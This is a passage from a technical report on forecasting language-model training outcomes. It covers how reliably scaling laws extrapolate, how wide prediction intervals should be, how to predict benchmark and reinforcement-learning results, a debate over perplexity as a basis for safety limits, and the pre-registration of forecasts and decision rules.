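Hoffmann's formula, fitted to all sizes, explained over 99% of the variation among runs inside the fitted range, even in the case where its forecasts were off by 5.2%. So a close fit to small runs is weak evidence that the curve will extrapolate well.

Videau and colleagues also tried the simpler law $L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$, fitted separately to runs with the same number of tokens per parameter. Near the best ratio, its average error on the most expensive runs was 0.8%, compared with 3.5% for Hoffmann's formula and 0.9% for their own formula. This supports keeping the ratio constant within a ladder. It doesn't cover a change of ratio between the ladder and the target run, as happens at Microsoft AI, which tests most architectures at 100 to 200 tokens per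 parameter but typically trains its main model at 500 to 1,000.

No method has been the most accurate in every comparison. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) tested several ways of choosing the test runs and fitting the curve, on language models and on models that match images with text. The target run used 20 times the compute of the largest test run. The combination that predicted the loss best for one type of model was not the best for the other.

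### How wide the margin of error should be

Much of the uncertainty comes from the floor. Suppose a lab has three runs of the invented baseline, at $C = 1$, 3.2 and 10, and doesn't know that the floor is 1.8. Curves with floors of 1.7 and 1.9 can both pass through the first and last runs exactly and miss the middle one by less than 0.001. Seed noise would hide errors that small, so the lab can't tell which floor is right. But at $C = 300$ the two curves predict losses of 2.246 and 2.260, and the difference of 0.015 is more than six times the candidate's lead at that scale. A curve with no floor predicts 2.211, which is 0.041 too low.

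Real fits have the same problem. For one of their collections of runs, Videau and colleagues estimated a floor of 0.45 with Hoffmann's formula and 0.03 with the exponent $k$. None of the runs was large enough for its loss to level off, so they don't conclude that the true floor is close to zero.

Even if the lab knows the floor, the error grows with distance. The logarithm of the loss above the floor is then a straight line in $x$, the logarithm of compute. If each of $n$ runs has noise $\sigma$ on this scale, the standard error of the line at $x$ is

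$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}.$$

For five evenly spaced budgets like ArchSpace's, the standard error of the forecast is $0.8\sigma$ at the largest budget, $1.3\sigma$ at ten times that budget and $1.9\sigma$ at a hundred times. Lourie and colleagues point out that the noise $\sigma$ includes errors from imperfect tuning as well as from seeds. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that estimating the loss floor makes the forecast more uncertain, and that a change in the optimization or the data can alter the curve.

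Standard intervals can be far too narrow because they assume the formula is correct. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi simulated losses for a family of models and found that 95% intervals contained the results at larger scales only 61% of the time.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose *conformal prediction*, which bases a forecast's margin of error on errors the scaling law has made. The lab fits the law to some of its runs, uses it to predict the others, and records the percentage errors. The margin around the new forecast is just large enough to cover about 90% of those errors. In the simulation, the resulting intervals contained the results 89.7% of the time.

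A 90% prediction interval based on held-out errors needs at least nine held-out runs, and a 95% interval needs 19, which is more than many labs will have. The standard guarantee also assumes that the new error comes from the same distribution as the old ones. If the held-out runs were all ten times larger than the runs in the fit, their errors are weak evidence of how far off a forecast will be for a run a thousand times larger. A lab with only a few runs can at least predict the loss at each size from the smaller runs and report those errors next to its forecast.

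### Telling two recipes apart

Choshen and colleagues found that scaling laws for published model families typically had an error of about 4% at best. Changing only the random seed had shifted losses by up to 3.5%. They still consider scaling laws useful for many decisions, because they found no widely adopted change that researchers had justified with a difference of less than 4%. That seems too generous to scaling laws, since SwiGLU, now a standard component, lowered the final loss by only 2.7% when Narang and colleagues retested it.

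For small differences in loss, the efficiency gain is roughly

$$\text{EG} \approx 1 + \frac{\Delta L}{\alpha\,(L-E)},$$

where $\Delta L$ is the candidate's lead. In the invented case, the denominator at $C = 300$ is only 0.045, so small errors in loss become large errors in compute. By the exact formula, if the forecast of the candidate's loss is off by 4% in either direction, the estimated gain could be anywhere from about 0.17 to 9.8.

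Even Delphi's accuracy would not be enough to choose between these two recipes. An error of 0.2% on a loss of 2.25 is 0.0045, twice the candidate's lead of 0.0023. With that error, the estimated gain could be anywhere from 0.95 to 1.16, so the lab couldn't tell whether the candidate was better or worse than the baseline. The lab could still predict either recipe's loss well enough to notice a serious fault in the target run.

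When two training recipes are compared, the errors in their forecasts may partly cancel. Choshen and colleagues note that their error measure can be too pessimistic for comparisons if both scaling laws are off in the same direction. Suppose each forecast has an error with a standard deviation of 0.0045. The recipe with the lower predicted loss is then better 64% of the time if the errors are independent, and 87% of the time if they have a correlation of 0.9.

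A lab can make the errors in its two forecasts more alike by training both recipes at the same budgets, with the same validation text and equally thorough tuning, and by fitting the same formula to both. It should also repeat the fit with a shared floor and with separate floors. If the preferred recipe changes, as it did when Lourie and colleagues compared post-norm with pre-norm, the small runs aren't enough to tell which recipe will do better at scale.

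In *DataDecide*, extrapolation was no better than a simple ranking for choosing data recipes. A lab that checks its scaling laws against past runs should therefore record how often the laws led to the right recipe and how much the wrong choices raised the loss, as well as the forecast errors. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) does something similar with Chinchilla's training runs. It fits laws to 221 runs of models with up to 4 billion parameters, and measures both the error on 24 larger models and the regret when the laws are used to choose among candidates.

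If the forecasts are too close to separate, the lab can measure the lead directly at the largest size its budget allows, but this takes many runs. With seed noise of 0.003, the invented lab would need one run of each recipe at $C = 3$ to identify the better one with 95% reliability, and ten of each at $C = 300$.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the target run costs. A 5% gain is worth about $27,000 on a run that costs as much as SmolLM3's, and about $14 million on a $280 million run. For the smaller run, the lab would probably do better to choose the recipe that is faster on its hardware or easier to tune.

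## Predicting benchmark scores and reinforcement learning results

A lab that can forecast the loss of a target run to within 0.2% may still not know whether the run is worth paying for. The lab usually wants a model that can do something, such as write working programs, and loss is only an indirect measure of that ability. Benchmark scores measure it more directly, but they are harder to extrapolate. On a hard benchmark, every model the lab can afford to test may score no better than guessing, even though a model a thousand times larger would get most of the questions right.

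### From compute to loss to accuracy

Researchers often get around this by forecasting in two steps. They first predict the *task loss*, which is the model's loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions. Task loss can fall steadily while accuracy stays at chance. They then convert task loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. For the first step, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, fit Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for model size and data to the task loss. For the second, they use this curve:

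$$\text{Acc}(L) = b + \frac{a}{1+e^{k(L-L_0)}}.$$

Here $L$ is the task loss, $b$ is roughly the score from guessing, $a+b$ is the highest score the curve can reach, $L_0$ is the loss at the curve's midpoint, and $k$ is its steepness.

An invented benchmark with four answer choices has a task loss of $0.5 + 0.7\,C^{-0.15}$, where $C$ is compute in multiples of the smallest run. Accuracy starts at 25% and can reach 95%, with $L_0 = 0.75$ and $k = 15$. The last column of the table uses a second curve, which levels off at 55% and has its midpoint at a loss of about 0.81.

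| Compute $C$ | Task loss | Accuracy, ceiling of 95% | Accuracy, ceiling of 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 25.1% | 25.1% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 37.6% | 35.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 60.4% | 46.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 77.7% | 51.3% |

A lab with runs only up to $C = 10$ can't tell the two curves apart, although they differ by 26 points at $C = 10{,}000$. At $C = 100$ the gap is still only 2.4 points, not much more than the chance error of a 1,000-question test. The lab therefore needs at least one test model that scores well above guessing. Bhagia and colleagues partly reduce this problem by adding an artificial data point with zero loss and 100% accuracy, which determines the top of the curve but not its middle.

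The second step can also magnify errors from the first. At $C = 1{,}000$, a task loss forecast that is 0.02 too high (less than 3%) makes the accuracy forecast about 5 points too low.

### Averages and single benchmarks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested a simpler version. They predicted ordinary loss on web text, and from it the average error rate on 17 benchmarks:

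$$\text{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}.$$

The largest target model had 6.9 billion parameters, and the runs used to forecast its performance took a twentieth of the compute needed to train it. Across three training datasets, the forecasts of the average error rate across benchmarks were off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.9% in relative terms. For HellaSwag alone, the same method was off by 26% to 82%.

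Errors on single benchmarks can cancel in an average, so such a forecast is more reliable for a lab that wants a generally better model than for a lab that wants a model that is better at programming. The 0.05% error was probably also partly luck. It rose to 10.6% when Gadre and colleagues left the largest run, a 1.4-billion-parameter model, out of the second fit. They had also chosen the 17 benchmarks from a list of 46 because a 154-million-parameter model already scored at least 10 points above chance on them. The main test therefore excluded benchmarks on which small models only guess.

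Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict the score on each benchmark separately, which is harder. They trained a ladder of 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used it to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI. Training the ladder took 3.2% of the compute used for the smaller OLMo 2 model and less than 1% of the compute used for both together. The table shows accuracy in percent.

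| Benchmark | 7 billion, predicted | 7 billion, actual | 13 billion, predicted | 13 billion, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| SocialIQA | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
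| ARC Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

The average error is about 4 points. On the two ARC benchmarks, the first step predicted too high a loss and the second predicted too low an accuracy for that loss, so the errors added up. The fit to the small models showed no sign of these errors. The first step's curves matched the ladder's task losses to within 1.2% on average but missed the targets' losses by 5% to 7%.

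The forecasts were more accurate for the difference between the two models' scores, which is what a lab needs when choosing between models. The predicted gain from the smaller model to the larger was off by 0.8 points on average and had the right sign on seven of the eight benchmarks. For ARC Challenge, both forecasts were more than 10 points too low, but the predicted gain was 1.2 points and the actual gain was 1.9. This is an easy comparison, because both models used the same data mix and the larger one also trained on more of it. The forecast errors might not cancel as well between models trained on different data mixes.

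Bhagia and colleagues also had to drop BoolQ and WinoGrande, because the ladder models' scores on them didn't rise steadily with scale. They scored every benchmark by the probability of each answer's text, as Hugging Face did in its small runs, so their MMLU forecasts don't apply to the usual version, in which models answer with a letter.

### Leaving out the middle step

In December 2025, researchers at Apple argued that the middle step does more harm than good. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict accuracy straight from compute, with the number of tokens per parameter held fixed:

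$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

For multiple-choice tests, $Q$ is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. With $\alpha = 0.3$, ten times the compute halves the left-hand side, which replaces $Q$ with its square root. If a model starts at 4%, each tenfold increase in compute would raise its score, first to 20%, then to 45%, 67% and 82%. This formula also produces an S-shaped rise, but it has two constants to fit instead of the nine in the two-step method.

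Krajewski and colleagues fitted both methods to runs of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs and predicted the scores of larger models. The direct formula had an average relative error of 2.0%, compared with 6.4% for the two-step method with an S-shaped curve. The two-step curves often fitted the small runs well but extrapolated worse.

The size of the advantage is uncertain, because in another comparison in the same paper the direct formula's average error was 4.7%, ranging from 0.6% to 13% across benchmarks. The largest target also used only 6.7 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. By the $6ND$ rule, the OLMo targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder model, and nobody has shown that the direct formula would beat the ladder when extrapolating that far. The direct formula also needs scores above chance. Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that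 scored less than 5 points above guessing, because such low scores varied too much to help the fit.

A neural network, rather than a formula, can forecast benchmark scores. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 144 of the DataDecide runs. It takes a model's benchmark scores from the first 20% of a training run and the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 tokens of text, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve that predicts accuracy from loss, even though the curve used the true future loss.

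Most of the improvement seems to come from including the early scores. On the ten main benchmarks, a version of the network without loss information had an average error of 2.1 points, compared with 1.8 for the full version. The network also picked the better of two model configurations 76.6% of the time, compared with about 64% for the S-shaped curve.

Unlike a ladder, this test gives a forecast only after the lab has completed a fifth of the target run. It can't prevent a disappointing run from starting, but it could help a lab decide whether to stop one. The network's stated range, meant to contain 80% of results, contained 77.6%, which is close enough that a lab could reasonably use it for that decision.

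### How many benchmarks follow a trend

All of these methods assume that scores follow a regular curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the 46 benchmarks from which Gadre and colleagues had chosen their 17. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to judge.

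The share depends on how researchers run the test, so it would differ for other models and tests. CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in DataDecide's, where the questions had a different number of answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend across DataDecide's models but a visible one across Gadre and colleagues' models, which covered a wider range of losses. Some of the 28 benchmarks may have been too hard for models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

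Krajewski and colleagues found regular trends on all twelve of their benchmarks, but they too report that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs by task. A lab can check this before relying on a forecast by plotting each benchmark's scores across its own ladder. It should exclude any benchmark that shows no trend there from the decision.

### Sudden jumps

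Researchers use the term *emergence* for abilities that seem to appear all at once as models grow. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability $p$, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

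| Each token right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The first column improves steadily, while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. Gadre and colleagues point out that this example is a special case of their formula, with perplexity $1/p$ and $\gamma$ equal to the length of the answer.

Lourie and colleagues, reviewing the evidence in 2026, conclude that well-chosen measures remove some of the irregularity in scores but not all of it. Other researchers have linked the remaining jumps to a threshold in loss, below which an ability starts to develop. If they are right, a lab can learn little about performance below the threshold from runs that stay above it, whatever it measures.

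Even where scoring explains the jump, the lab may still care about the strict score, because a program with one wrong token often doesn't run. The lab can forecast the smoother measure and convert it back, much as OpenAI did when it extrapolated the logarithm of the pass rate on programming problems for GPT-4. But the conversion magnifies small forecasting errors. For a ten-token answer, if the lab forecasts a per-token accuracy $p$ of 0.95 and it turns out to be 0.93, the predicted score is 60% and the actual score is 48%.

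### Equal loss and equal ability

If benchmark scores are so hard to forecast, a lab might prefer to use loss and trust that ability will follow. The evidence for doing so, which also supports ranking architectures by loss, comes from a 2025 study by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues. According to Lourie and colleagues, the match between loss and ability holds across model sizes, hyperparameters and tokenizers too, but only if the models learned from the same data. (Sigmoid attention was an exception.)

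Changing the data breaks the correspondence between loss and benchmark scores because loss is an average over many kinds of text. Suppose model A has a loss of 1.0 on code and 3.0 on prose, and model B has 2.0 on both. On validation text that is half code and half prose, both have a loss of 2.0, yet A is probably much better at programming. A's loss would be 1.4 if the validation text were 80% code and 2.6 if it were 80% prose, while B's would stay at 2.0.

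Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, on questions about conversations. The RedPajama models scored higher than C4 models with the same loss on C4 text, but lower than C4 models with the same loss on text in programming languages. A lab choosing training data therefore needs benchmark results as well as losses, or at least losses on several kinds of text that resemble the model's intended use.

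### Perplexity as a yardstick for the industry

In November 2026 the same question came up in a debate about safety policy. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. Under the proposal, each company could commit not to pass a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models to a certain degree.

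OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code that it kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4, agreeing that loss is an excellent research tool but arguing that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss also leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

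Ranking models by loss can even put them in the wrong order. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's reply, reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 versus about 0.90) but also a lower capability score (137, which was 12 points below o3's). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they are almost three years apart.

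The measure is also hard to compare between companies, because they use different tokenizers and training data. Measuring loss per byte instead of per token mostly corrects for the tokenizers, but the example of models A and B shows why it can't correct for the data. A company could also lower its score by training on text that resembles the test text, without making the model more useful. A research team whose ideas are judged by validation loss has the same incentive, which is one reason to keep a second, unrelated measure for the final choice.

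Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on loss would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Labs can still use loss to screen pretraining changes on fixed data, but to predict how good the finished model will be, they also have to forecast what reinforcement learning will add.

### Forecasting reinforcement learning

In this kind of training, the model attempts problems, an automatic checker or another model scores the attempts, and the training program makes successful attempts more likely. The success rate can't exceed 100%, so it has to level off eventually. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the rise with an S-shaped curve:

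$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

$R_0$ is the success rate before training, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets the steepness of the curve. The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU hours. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU hours of a run and correctly predicted how it would continue up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they used the first 16,000 GPU hours to predict the results up to 45,000.

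So the forecasts needed between a third and a half of the run, compared with the 1% or so that the OLMo ladder used. The formula shows why an early forecast is difficult. When $C$ is far below $C_{\text{mid}}$, it reduces to

$$R(C) \approx R_0 + (A - R_0)\left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\right)^{B}.$$

A fit to this early part can find the ratio of $A - R_0$ to $C_{\text{mid}}^{B}$, but not their individual values. Suppose one recipe has a ceiling of 65% and a midpoint of 3,000 GPU hours, and another has a ceiling of 95% and a midpoint of 5,000. Both start at 20% with $B = 1$. After 300 GPU hours, their success rates are 24.1% and 24.2%. After 30,000, they are 61% and 84%.

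Khatri and colleagues found that recipes differ in their ceilings, while many details, such as how the recipe normalizes rewards or orders the problems, mainly change how quickly the model approaches its ceiling. A recipe that starts fast may therefore fall behind later. If a third invented recipe has a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint of 1,000 hours, it leads the 65% recipe by 35% to 31% after 1,000 hours. The two are equal at 3,000 hours, and after 10,000 the 65% recipe leads by 55% to 47%. A test that stopped at 1,000 hours would pick the 50% recipe, which is the wrong choice for a long run. If a lab can't run each candidate well past the bend in its curve, it should at least avoid rejecting a slow starter that is still gaining steadily.

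The validation problems in that study were of the same kind as the training problems, so an accurate forecast doesn't guarantee gains on other tasks. The forecast also covers only the later part of a run that has already started. Labs can't use it to predict which of two pretraining recipes will give the better model after reinforcement learning, and they can't use the studies of benchmark scores for that either. Gadre and colleagues list the effect of post-training as an open question, and Krajewski and colleagues warn that it can change how accuracy depends on compute.

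The chance that a pretrained model solves a problem at least once in many attempts might help predict its results after reinforcement learning, because this kind of reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 independent attempts. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, Krajewski and colleagues could predict this rate from pretraining compute and the number of attempts, with an average error of 2.8 points on combinations left out of the fit. They didn't test whether pretrained models with a higher rate also perform better after reinforcement learning. A lab could test this by giving a few small models with different pretraining recipes the same short course of reinforcement learning, then comparing their ranking by this rate beforehand with their ranking by performance afterward.

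## Writing the prediction and the decision rule down in advance

Whichever test a lab uses, somebody has to decide whether the result is good enough to justify paying for the target run. Pre-registration means writing down the forecast, the measure and the pass mark in advance. This doesn't make the forecast more accurate, but it lets the lab count how often the test led to the right decision, and it prevents anyone from quietly moving the pass mark after seeing the score.

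People can change a pass mark after seeing the results without meaning to cheat. Suppose a team expects a new data mix to raise its average score on ten benchmarks by one point. The average rises by only 0.3, but one benchmark shows a clear gain, and the team decides that this was the one it cared about most. A useless change with a 5% chance of showing a clear gain on each of ten independent benchmarks has a 40% chance of showing at least one.

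The choice of measure can matter even more. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work on predicting how often people re-post messages on social media. Using the same data and model specification, researchers could predict with nearly 100% accuracy whether a post would get at least ten re-posts, but their $R^2$ for the number of re-posts was only about 35%. Few posts reach ten, so high accuracy is easy to achieve, as it was in Finley's tornado forecasts. A team that tried both measures could report the first as a success and leave out the second.

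### A one-page template

Hofman and colleagues propose registering in two steps. Researchers define the problem before they train anything, then record the details of the finished model before they test it. A training gate has two similar points for registering, before the first small run and before the target run.

In the example below, an invented lab wants to replace AdamW in a run at $C = 100{,}000$. It uses the baseline from the scaling-law examples, $L = 1.8 + 0.8\,C^{-0.1}$.

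| Entry | When to write it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Before the small runs | With equal tuning, optimizer B needs less compute than AdamW to reach the same loss, and still will at $C = 100{,}000$. |
| Cheap test | Before the small runs | Try 16 settings of each optimizer at $C = 3$. Use a fixed formula to carry the best ones to $C = 30$ and $C = 300$. |
| Metric | Before the small runs | Final loss on one fixed set of held-out text, converted to an efficiency gain over AdamW. |
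| Seeds | Before the small runs | Three for each optimizer at $C = 30$ and $C = 300$. |
| Pass mark | Before the small runs | An average gain of at least 1.10 at $C = 300$, and no more than 0.15 below the gain at $C = 30$. |
| Decision | Before the small runs | If B passes, the target run uses B. If B fails, it uses AdamW. |
| Permitted deviations | Before the small runs | After a hardware fault, repeat the run with the same seed. If training with B diverges, B fails. |
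| Result of the gate | Before the launch | Gains of 1.19 at $C = 30$ and 1.16 at $C = 300$. B passes. |
| Predicted target result | Before the launch | A final loss of 2.049, with an 80% interval from 2.039 to 2.059. |
| Response to the target result | Before the launch | Inside the interval, keep the scaling law. Outside it, look for a fault, then refit the law and reconsider the width of the next interval. |
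| Deviations in the target run | Before the launch | Restarting from a checkpoint is fine. Date any change to the data or settings and state its expected effect on the loss. |

The small runs take about 2% of the target run's compute. With seed noise of 0.003, an optimizer with no advantage would pass about 4% of the time, and one with a steady gain of 1.2 would fail about 7% of the time. The lab can calculate both rates before it trains anything, and change the pass mark or the number of seeds if either is too high. An optimizer whose gain declines slowly with scale can still pass, because three seeds can't reliably detect the decline.

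The forecast for AdamW at full size is 2.053, which lies inside the interval for B. The target run therefore tests the scaling law, but it can't show whether choosing B was right. To find out, the lab has to train both optimizers at a larger size occasionally. One run of each at $C = 3{,}000$ would take 6% of the target run's compute. If B's gain held at 1.16, the lab would pick the better optimizer from these runs about 89% of the time.

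Hofman and colleagues suggest that researchers simply save dated copies of the form with their code. Services such as AsPredicted and the Open Science Framework also time-stamp a plan and let researchers keep it private until they choose to publish it.

A decision rule can be very short. *E4B screen* (2026), an entry in a project's public log, describes a plan to train a model called E4B on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The plan listed four ways to process a batch, first whole and then in smaller and smaller chunks, and ruled out a launch if even the last one didn't fit. All four ran out of memory before completing one training step. Without the rule, someone would probably have suggested a fifth way, but the project didn't launch the run and referred the next decision to its owner.

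### GPT-4 and Marin

The most famous forecasts of this kind are OpenAI's for GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, researchers used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict its final loss on internal code. They made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using its partial results, and it was very accurate.

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval's 164 programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It registered these forecasts before GPT-4's training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI published a graph only for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems.

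So the coding forecast worked for problems that small models could sometimes solve, but it gives little information about the hardest ones, which a lab might care about most. OpenAI also published the forecasts together with the results, so outsiders could not verify that the forecasts came first.

Marin publishes its forecasts before the results exist. It did so for Delphi, and then for a mixture-of-experts model launched in spring 2026, which has 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. Backlist reports that this model's final loss was lower than the registered forecast of 2.252. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, puts the loss within 1% of the forecast, so it was between about 2.23 and 2.252.

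A margin of 1%, like Delphi's 0.2%, is narrow enough to reveal a serious fault but too wide to choose between two recipes with similar losses. The invented baseline has the same loss of 2.252 at $C = 300$, and it would need 67% more compute to reduce that loss by 1%.

### When a run beats its forecast

A loss lower than predicted is still a forecast error, even though it's good news about the model. If forecasts are medians, half of all runs should beat them, so one run that does is no evidence of a problem. Five in a row would happen only about 3% of the time if the forecasts were unbiased and their errors independent.

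A gate that relies on overly pessimistic forecasts will reject some ideas that would have worked. And if a lab judges a new recipe by whether it beats the forecast for the old one, a forecast that is too pessimistic will make the new recipe look better than it is.

Intervals need a check too. If a lab's 80% intervals are right and the errors are independent, there is about a 3% chance that five or fewer of ten will contain the result. If the intervals really cover only half of results, the chance is about 62%. Ten runs are often enough to expose badly overconfident forecasts, but not small errors in the width. Marin has made a good start. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that a second mixture-of-experts run, Snowball, also finished within 1% of its target.

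Marin's next forecast will be harder to judge. The team used runs 300 times smaller to predict how a model with 535 billion parameters would score on Paloma, a standard benchmark of how well models predict text. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls the forecast a lower bound on performance, because the team planned to keep improving the model during the run. They did change the data mix before pretraining finished on November 5.

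A lower bound can be wrong in only one direction, so a model that beats it provides little evidence about the forecast's accuracy. Improving the model was surely more important than keeping the experiment clean. But the team could have done both by recording the expected effect of each change when they made it, as in the last row of the template, and adding these effects to the original forecast.

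### What registration changed in medicine and psychology

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) traces modern preregistration to parapsychology, where the editor of a new journal introduced it in 1974. Medicine later adopted it on a much larger scale.

In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large, publicly funded US trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, after researchers had begun to register that outcome in advance, only 2 did. Twelve of those 25 found a benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so researchers could have claimed many more successes if they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards. Registration may explain only part of the drop, because ordinary care for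 heart disease also improved over these decades, which makes a benefit harder to find.

Psychology shows a similar gap. In a *registered report*, reviewers judge the research plan before there are any results, and the journal promises to publish the study whatever the outcome. Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that the first hypothesis was confirmed in 44% of 71 registered reports, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers. Researchers may prefer registered reports for ideas they doubt, which would widen the gap, but a 96% success rate is still hard to believe in any field that tests uncertain ideas.

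Registration works less well when nobody compares the plan with the report. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals as they came out, and 58 had left out registered outcomes or added new ones without saying so. A lab that files its pass marks should have someone other than the idea's author check the results against them.

### Trials in machine learning

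Machine-learning researchers tried registered reports at a series of workshops, with a small trial at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2019 and a full pilot at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, in 2020. Under the procedure described in NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment*, authors submitted a paper with an experimental protocol but no results, and ran the experiments after acceptance. Reviewers had no scores to compare, so they judged the argument for the idea and the design of the experiment.

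The organizers of the 2020 pre-registration workshop hoped to change the incentive to beat the best published score, which leads researchers to leave out failures that other groups then repeat. *The pre-registration workshop* (Albanie, Henriques and colleagues) describes how the workshop was repeated in 2021, with a panel on the 2020 authors' experience.

The workshops had little lasting effect. Papers from the 2020 pilot appeared in a volume of proceedings, but in 2023 Søgaard and colleagues found no publications or change in practice from the 2019 and 2021 workshops, although the 2021 website had promised papers. They also cite a complaint from 2021 that no AI conference or journal supported pre-registration. The simpler practice of recording a forecast without asking reviewers to approve it has spread since then. Marin does this, and Thrush and colleagues did it for their tests of data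 selection.

Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use their template. In 90-minute sessions, the students built models to predict depression in teenagers from survey data. Beforehand, they received the training data with the outcomes shuffled, so they could get to know the variables without seeing which ones predicted depression.

Several students found it hard to commit to an exact plan. One wanted to register two versions of the problem, and others were vague about how they would fill in missing answers. Another student registered a plan to fill them in with the mean, later decided that the most common value would be better, but kept to the mean because of the plan. Registration can lead people to keep a worse method in this way, though the template would have allowed the student to change the method and report the change.

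The researchers then asked what the students would do if the test score came out lower than expected. Half described going back to the test data, such as by trying new settings until the score improved, even though they had just spent over an hour with a template designed to prevent this. Five of the six still saw benefits in the procedure. With six students and no comparison group, the study can't show how much the template improves results, but it suggests that a template won't be enough without an explanation of its purpose.

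### The case against

The main debate about pre-registration in AI concerns natural language processing (NLP). *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) argues for it. Søgaard and colleagues respond with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, one for pre-registration and one against. Both papers are about academic publishing, and some objections look different for a lab deciding about a training run.

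One worry is that registration discourages discovery. Van Miltenburg and colleagues accept that researchers often find their best hypotheses by looking at data, but say that only the later study testing those hypotheses needs to be registered. In the dialogue, the skeptic replies that registration would come to be seen as a sign of quality, and supervisors would steer students towards safe tests of existing ideas.

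A lab can keep the two activities apart fairly easily. Before the 535-billion-parameter run, Dial looked through many plots by hand for problems that nobody had thought of. One problem was a setting for the model's input layer that looked fine until the learning rate rose by a fifth, when growing spikes appeared in the gradients. Registering a forecast didn't prevent this search, which found a problem that no registered hypothesis would have covered.

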